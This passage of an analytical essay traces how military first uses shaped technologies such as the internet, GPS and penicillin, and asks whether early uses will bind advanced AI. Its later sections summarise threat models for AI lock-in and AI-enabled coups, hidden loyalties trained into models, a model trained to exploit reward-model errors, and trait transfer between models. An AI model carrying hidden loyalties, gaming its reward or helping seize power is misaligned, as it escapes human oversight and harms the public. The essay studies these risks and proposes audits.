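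This is good evidence that the direction of American invention changed. Europe's general poverty after the war cannot explain the change, because the comparison is between technologies within each country. The Cold War might explain it, since the American military kept buying radar, missiles and electronics on a scale that Britain and France could not match. The test of later government funding does not rule this out, because it compared places within the United States. The comparison of technologies also does not show whether other kinds of research shrank.

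More recent defence spending seems to have increased the amount of research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) compared industries across wealthy countries and individual companies in France. Governments may fund industries that were about to expand anyway, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The researchers therefore predicted each industry's defence research funding from changes in national defence budgets, which usually have more to do with wars and politics than with an industry's prospects. For example, when a government raises its defence budget, aerospace is likely to gain much more than food processing.

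They found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research by 5 to 6 per cent. Productivity also rose, and companies in the same industry in other countries did more research. Public money therefore did not simply replace private money. Among the four possibilities in the table, the result fits growth in the military field better than substitution of one funder for another, though an industry's extra researchers must still come from somewhere.

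The extra spending also shifts private research slightly towards the industries that armies need. If two industries each do 100 units of private research and one gets 10 per cent more public money, its private research rises to about 105.5 units and its share of the total rises from 50 to 51.3 per cent. These are averages for whole industries, so they do not show whether aerospace companies worked on fighter jets or on quieter airliners.

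### The internet and satellite navigation

Some military technologies later gained uses almost unrelated to their original ones. In 1969 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) connected computers at four research centres in the western United States, mainly so that researchers could share expensive machines. By 1983 its network used the same rules for passing data that the internet uses today. The military moved its own traffic to a separate network that year, other agencies connected universities, and by 1995 private companies were running the main American links. Online shopping, video and social media came later, from people with no connection to defence.

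The internet could change purpose easily because it carries small packets of data regardless of their contents. ARPA also let anyone read and use the technical rules, so no owner could charge for them or forbid a use. CERN did the same with the World Wide Web in 1993 by giving up its rights to the software.

The internet's first use shaped its design. David Clark, one of its main architects, explained how in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The designers had a military setting in mind, so they gave high priority to keeping the network running when parts of it failed and very little to keeping track of who was using it. Clark thought that designers of a commercial network would have reversed those priorities.

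The internet's address format has been especially hard to change. In the 1970s the designers gave each address 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. That was plenty for a research network but not enough for the whole world, and the central supply ran out in 2011. Engineers had published a replacement with far more addresses in the 1990s, yet in 2025 only about half of Google's users were connecting through it. As in Arthur's model, a company gains little by switching while most others still use the old system. The internet's technical details were therefore locked in even though its uses remained open.

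Satellite navigation was different because its owner kept control. The Pentagon approved the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973 to guide forces and weapons. After a Soviet fighter shot down an off-course Korean airliner in September 1983, President Reagan promised civilians free use of the system. But the Pentagon degraded the civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres so that enemies could not use it against American forces. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, and accuracy improved overnight to roughly 10 or 20 metres.

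For years, the military's control held back civilian uses that needed precision, such as finding the right street. The US Coast Guard partly undid this by broadcasting corrections from stations on land that cancelled out most of the error. Europe and China built their own systems partly because they disliked depending on a signal that the Pentagon could degrade. Phones, farm machinery and banks now use GPS for purposes that its designers were not paid to consider.

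A submarine reactor's design reflects its first customer's purpose more than a navigation signal does. Ships need compact reactors, but a power station on land that uses the same design benefits little from the compactness and still takes on the design's other features. Bomber pilots and taxi drivers use a navigation signal in the same way, to find their position.

### Penicillin

Wartime spending on penicillin also served a need that civilians shared. Alexander Fleming discovered the drug in London in 1928, and by 1941 a team at Oxford had shown that it could cure infections in people. But the team could make only tiny amounts, and British drug companies were too busy with the war to make much more. In July 1941 two of its members, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, went to the United States for help making more.

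Scientists at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that the penicillin mould grew much better in a by-product of corn processing. They also found a more productive strain on a melon from a local market. Drug companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of shallow dishes. American production of penicillin rose more than 300-fold, from about 21 billion units in 1943 to 6.8 trillion in 1945. The drug went on general sale in March 1945.

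The OSRD supported the work and helped companies share what they learned. But even a powerful buyer with a clear goal could not dictate which method would work. The OSRD had also hoped that chemists could make penicillin without the mould, which Gross and Sampat list among its projects that failed despite early enthusiasm. No one made penicillin this way until 1957.

The armed forces took most of the early supply of penicillin, but soldiers had the same infections as everyone else, so the cheap doses developed for them could also treat children. The companies then used their fermentation tanks and expertise to make other antibiotics, including streptomycin, the first effective drug for tuberculosis. Path dependence here extended a humanitarian use that the army had paid for. The war probably sped up penicillin by years, but it is hard to argue that it changed the direction of the drug's development,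 because peacetime doctors would have wanted the same thing.

### Is harmful lock-in real?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that history matters but doubt that markets often get stuck with bad technologies. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they point out that people use "lock-in" for different situations. Some early choices persist and do no harm, like a country's decision to drive on the right. Others turn out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis see an economic failure only where people knew of a better option that was worth the cost of switching and still did not switch. They think almost nobody has found a convincing example.

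The most famous proposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with it although August Dvorak had designed a faster layout in the 1930s. A wartime US Navy experiment had apparently shown that the cost of retraining typists would pay for itself within days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiment was badly designed and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably helped run it. A more careful government study in 1956 found that ten typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard did no better than ten others given extra practice on QWERTY.

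Video recorders are a weak example too. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* presents both QWERTY and VHS as inferior technologies that won. But Sony's Betamax went on sale before VHS and had the early lead, so under the simple model it should have won. VHS tapes could hold a whole film when Betamax tapes held only an hour, and many buyers understandably cared more about that than about small differences in picture quality.

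Liebowitz and Margolis also have a general reason for doubt. If a rejected technology is much better, somebody can make money by getting people to adopt it. Its owner might pay the first customers to switch and recover the cost from later ones. In the example where A improves twice as fast, if A's owner acted soon after B took the lead, it would need to offer the next person who prefers A only slightly more than 1. This argument is good where the better technology has a rich and patient owner, but weaker where nobody owns it or where its owner acts only after B has 100 customers.

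David replied in *Path Dependence, Its Critics and the Quest for "Historical Economics"* (2001) that path dependence describes how an outcome comes about and need not imply that the outcome is bad. He thought Liebowitz and Margolis had set a standard of proof that hardly any case could meet. Changing a technology's course is cheapest at the start, when people know least about which option is better. By the time they have good evidence, switching may cost more than it is worth, and the critics would then count the result as efficient.

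Evidence of harm would also be scarce even if harm were common. To prove that a rejected technology was better, someone would have to develop it as fully as the winner, and companies rarely do that. Dvorak's keyboard was an exception because anyone could build one and test it in a few weeks. A fair test of a different kind of nuclear reactor would take decades and billions of dollars.

Railways come closer to an undisputed case. Australia's colonies chose different track gauges in the nineteenth century, and passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains at the border until 1962. The drawbacks were obvious, but Liebowitz and Margolis could still deny that a market had failed, because colonial governments had chosen the gauges and conversion was so expensive that waiting may have been sensible for much of that time.

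Their objection is therefore strong against the claim that consumers are surrounded by inferior products, but weaker against the cases of reactors and machine tools, where a government paid for development, bought the first units and did not need to make a profit. An owner can also steer a technology without causing harm. Even if light water is as good as any other reactor design, and electronics was an excellent field for American inventors to enter, the Navy and the OSRD would still have influenced what engineers worked on for decades afterwards.

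## Whether first uses would bind advanced AI

A nuclear power station does one job for decades, which helps explain why the Navy's early choice of reactor lasted. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months and can use each one for many jobs. Early uses could still affect chips, data, laws and company finances, and perhaps behaviors that pass from one model to the next.

### Chips and data centres

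Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers knew the main training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow for it, and the approach succeeded widely only when people ran it on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, by Hooker's account, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

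Current hardware makes other ideas harder to pursue. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images that keeps track of how the parts of an object fit together. It runs badly on AI chips because manufacturers have tuned the chips to multiply large matrices. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, so a manufacturer needed a use that would last more than three years, and few untested ideas are certain to stay in use that long.

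Since 2020 companies have bet far more heavily on one design, the transformer. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that such specialisation could leave text diffusion without efficient hardware. Text diffusion models refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. They are a poor example because many of them have a transformer inside, so Nvidia's ordinary AI chips suit them too. In February 2025 the start-up Inception released a text diffusion model that wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second on those chips.

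Mamba, a 2023 alternative to the transformer that carries forward a running summary of the text, fits Hooker's argument better. In 2024 its inventors reworked it so that most of the calculation became matrix multiplication, which made the central step two to eight times faster. Nvidia released models in 2025 that mix Mamba with transformer layers. The idea survived, but only after its inventors adapted it to the chips. SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, calls an idea that cannot be adapted in this way "at best a high-risk long shot". *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too, because writing software for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available gives manufacturers a market.

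The hardware lottery affects how AI works much more than what people use it for. A chip designed to run transformers runs them equally well for a hospital and an army. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Once the data centre is built, its owner gains by keeping it open as long as customers together pay more than $0.9 billion a year. The owner therefore has a reason to keep the computing capacity in use, but not to reserve it for the first customer. A classified data centre is an exception, since a hospital doesn't need its guards and secure connections.

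Similarly, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that owning a software platform such as PyTorch, which researchers use to build models, lets a company shape the field's default designs and benchmarks. But Meta, which created PyTorch, handed it to an independent foundation in 2022, so a company can also give up this influence.

### Data and tests for one kind of customer

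Developers improve what they can measure. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of work from 44 occupations. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American output and picked the office jobs with the largest total wages in each. A lab that trains its models to do well on GDPval will make them better at work that employers already spend a lot on. Labs also buy simulated workplaces where models can practise tasks, and The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year.

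A company that wants to measure something else can do so quickly. Four months before GDPval, OpenAI published HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations and marking criteria written with the help of 262 doctors. Building such a test costs little compared with training a model. Specialised training data is harder to replace. Training a model on labelled drone video does very little to help it interpret X-rays, and a company that wants X-rays has to negotiate with hospitals and protect patients' privacy, however good its general model is.

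### Habits trained into models

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the Tiananmen Square killings. Smith and colleagues treat this as a case of developers building their values into an open model. But in February the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, and released a version that answered questions about them. Perplexity reported that the model reasoned as well as before.

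Perplexity could do this because it had the model's weights. A customer who pays to use a closed model can give it new instructions but can retrain it only as far as the owner allows. The owner can also keep the behavior in every later version.

Habits can also spread without anyone intending it. In July 2025 researchers working with Anthropic gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the lists, which never mentioned owls. The second model chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12 per cent before the training. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. A habit could therefore spread this way through one lab's successive models, but probably not to a rival's.

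### Procurement terms and laws

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms affect what limits suppliers may place on military customers. Civilian purchasing rules can also affect how models are trained. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and in December the White House budget office told agencies to write these standards into their contracts. A developer that doesn't want to maintain a separate government model has a reason to train its ordinary one to comply, and all its other customers would then get a model that behaves as the government prefers.

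Laws can favour one use of AI by exempting it. The European Union's AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk and requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight, but it exempts systems made solely for military purposes. Such rules last until a government changes them, and companies that have paid to comply may resist a change that would let in cheaper competitors. Even so, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by more than a year.

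### Profits that pay for the next model

Programming is probably the early use that has done most to finance later AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, whose main business is software development, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Coding tools also help a lab more directly than other products do, because the lab can use them to build its next model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. A lab that had started with hospitals would have earned fees, but a better diagnostic tool would not have sped up its research in the same way. Every lab, whoever controls it, therefore has a reason to keep improving at code.

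A company can spend its profits on anything, including malaria research. Profits preserve the company's lead, and therefore the power of whoever controls it, more reliably than they preserve the use of AI that earned them.

### What cheap, adaptable models change

Early uses matter less if later users can adapt the same model cheaply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

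A use that can pay only 1/k of today's price becomes affordable after

t = ln k / ln f

years, where f is the number of times by which the price falls each year. If a charity can afford a hundredth of what a software company pays, it has to wait about 1.8 years when f is 13. The wait is longer if the fall slows down. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a particular score drops 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At 4.7 the charity waits three years. Other measurements differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a yearly fall of 3.2-fold on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another, and a second study that found anything from 10-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance.

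These figures measure the cost of answering test questions, so they probably overstate how fast useful work gets cheaper. A hospital also pays for failed attempts and for the doctor who checks the results. Readers of the Epoch summary raised this objection and pointed out that investors may be subsidising the prices.

As models get cheaper, the other costs become more important. Suppose a company must spend 60 on running a model and 40 on medical records, trials and approval before it can sell a diagnostic tool. If the cost of the model falls 13-fold, it drops to less than 5, but the total is still nearly 45, and almost nine tenths of that is for the records, trials and approval. An incumbent that already has the records and the approval keeps that advantage.

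Falling costs and easy retraining therefore weaken some of these influences far more than others. General capability becomes available to latecomers, and unwanted behaviors in open-weight models become easy to remove. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Martindale (2026) adds in *The price of AI is crashing* that customers have little reason to stay with one supplier when prices fall this fast.

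Open models that catch up with frontier ones leave laws, specialised data and an owner's control of a closed model largely unchanged, along with the leading labs' profits, at least for now. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that frontier labs' own costs are falling too, which makes open models less of a threat to them than the lag alone suggests. Where a general model is enough, an owner's early priorities seem likely to delay other uses by a few years at most. The delay could be much longer in medicine or defence, where a newcomer needs more than a good model.

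### The argument that control could become permanent

Those estimates assume that rivals, customers and governments can still act. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could let whoever holds power remove that possibility. They say that a feature of society is locked in once the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply. The feature itself may go on changing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument with the example of a dominant power that wants to fix a constitution for ever:

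1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI authority over police and military robots, which also prevent anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals are still the same.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. He accepts that nothing in history has lasted this way, but thinks history is a poor guide here because rulers have always died, and they could neither choose their successors' values nor build institutions that reliably served their aims after death.

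Storing the original is the easy part. If ten copies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being lost in a given year, and the owner replaces any that are lost, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But copying does not protect against a mistake in the original, because every copy repeats it. The scheme depends on step 1, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI system a complicated goal and be confident that it will hold in circumstances its makers never imagined.

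It also depends on the ruler having no serious rivals. MacAskill thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI. Even without one, a country could lock in a constitution at home, and two countries could bind themselves to a treaty if each could inspect the other's AI systems. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a company or country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming resources in space, since about a billion times more solar energy is available in the solar system than reaches Earth. Karnofsky also takes lock-in seriously, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

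### How a small group might seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI might help a few people seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who can stop it if enough of them refuse. Employees have checked the leaders of AI companies in the same way. OpenAI's staff, for example, forced the board to bring back Sam Altman. If AI systems did these people's work, leaders would no longer need their consent.

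A head of government could then deploy military systems that obey only one person. A developer could do much the same by training a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later buys. If that model helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A lab's leaders could also keep for themselves a model far better than any other at strategy, weapons design and cyber attacks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to let auditors look for hidden loyalties, and to share the most dangerous capabilities among several independent bodies.

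One experiment suggests that audits can work if auditors have enough access. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data identified the aim. The fourth team could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. An army that buys AI as a service would be in the fourth team's position. The hidden aim, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored the model's answers, was also fairly mild, and the model's makers weren't trying to conceal a coup.

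### Competition and politics as limits

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal software leads to permanent values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias post replying to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, he argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely and still change their values, and that computer programs decay even though anyone can copy them perfectly. He also argues that immortality doesn't lead to a takeover, since immortal beings could go on competing. Hanson thinks the argument works only if one AI system gets far ahead of all others, which he considers unlikely. He worries more about the remedy, because a central power strong enough to restrain competition between values could itself lock them in.

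The comparison with firms and programs is only partly convincing. Programs decay mostly because the machines and people around them change, and nobody has built a program to prevent those changes. Still, an AGI enforcing a constitution for centuries would have to apply it to inventions its makers had never heard of, and each ruling could move it further from its original meaning. Reloading the original AGI would help only if that version could understand how the world had changed.

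Competition makes it harder for a lab to seize power as long as rivals stay close behind. A three-month lead in 2026 gives a lab little time to overpower anyone. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same three months would contain two and a half years of progress at the present rate, which might be enough. The rival would speed up too, but always with a weaker research system.

A company trying to seize power with AI would also have to overcome governments, which control armies, borders and electricity supplies. Within a few months in 2026, the American government barred Anthropic from Pentagon systems and suspended its exports of new models, and Anthropic's main defences were courts and public opinion. On that evidence, a head of government is better placed than a founder to seize power with AI, and a founder would probably need the government's help. A lab that can refuse to help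 a head of government seize power is therefore a safeguard, but only as long as the government leaves it able to refuse.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong raised another difficulty for would-be rulers. They would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them when no human force could restrain those systems. If the systems' real aims differed from the rulers', the systems could keep that power for themselves. The rulers' choices would then not become permanent, but other people would be no freer.

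Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that this concentration is a political choice, though others see it as a technical trend. He wants governments, donors and companies to fund an open research centre with enough computing power to work at the frontier. He admits that the centre could not match the largest labs' budgets. It could still train outsiders to check the labs' claims, a skill that auditors looking for hidden loyalties would need.

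### Evidence that would separate the two views

Some of the disagreement is about events without precedent, but researchers could measure several things that would favour one side or the other.

| What to observe | If early choices fade | If early choices last |
|---|---|---|
| Successive models' skill at programming and in neglected fields | Neglected fields catch up without special effort | The gap widens |
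| Cost of taking an AI product into a new field | Falls nearly as fast as the cost of running models | Hardly falls, because data and approval dominate |
| Lead of the best private model over its rivals | Stays at a few months | Grows as AI does more of the research |
| Loyalties that researchers plant as a test | Outside auditors usually find them | They survive audits and pass to successor models |
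| Staff refusals to carry out a leader's order | The leader has to give way | AI systems do the work instead |

The lead of private models over public ones is the hardest of these to observe, because labs do not usually say how good their unreleased systems are. Requiring labs to report this confidentially to a regulator would help. Researchers can study planted loyalties now by training a hidden loyalty into a small model, letting that model help train several generations of successors, and testing whether auditors who were not told about the loyalty can find it in the last one.
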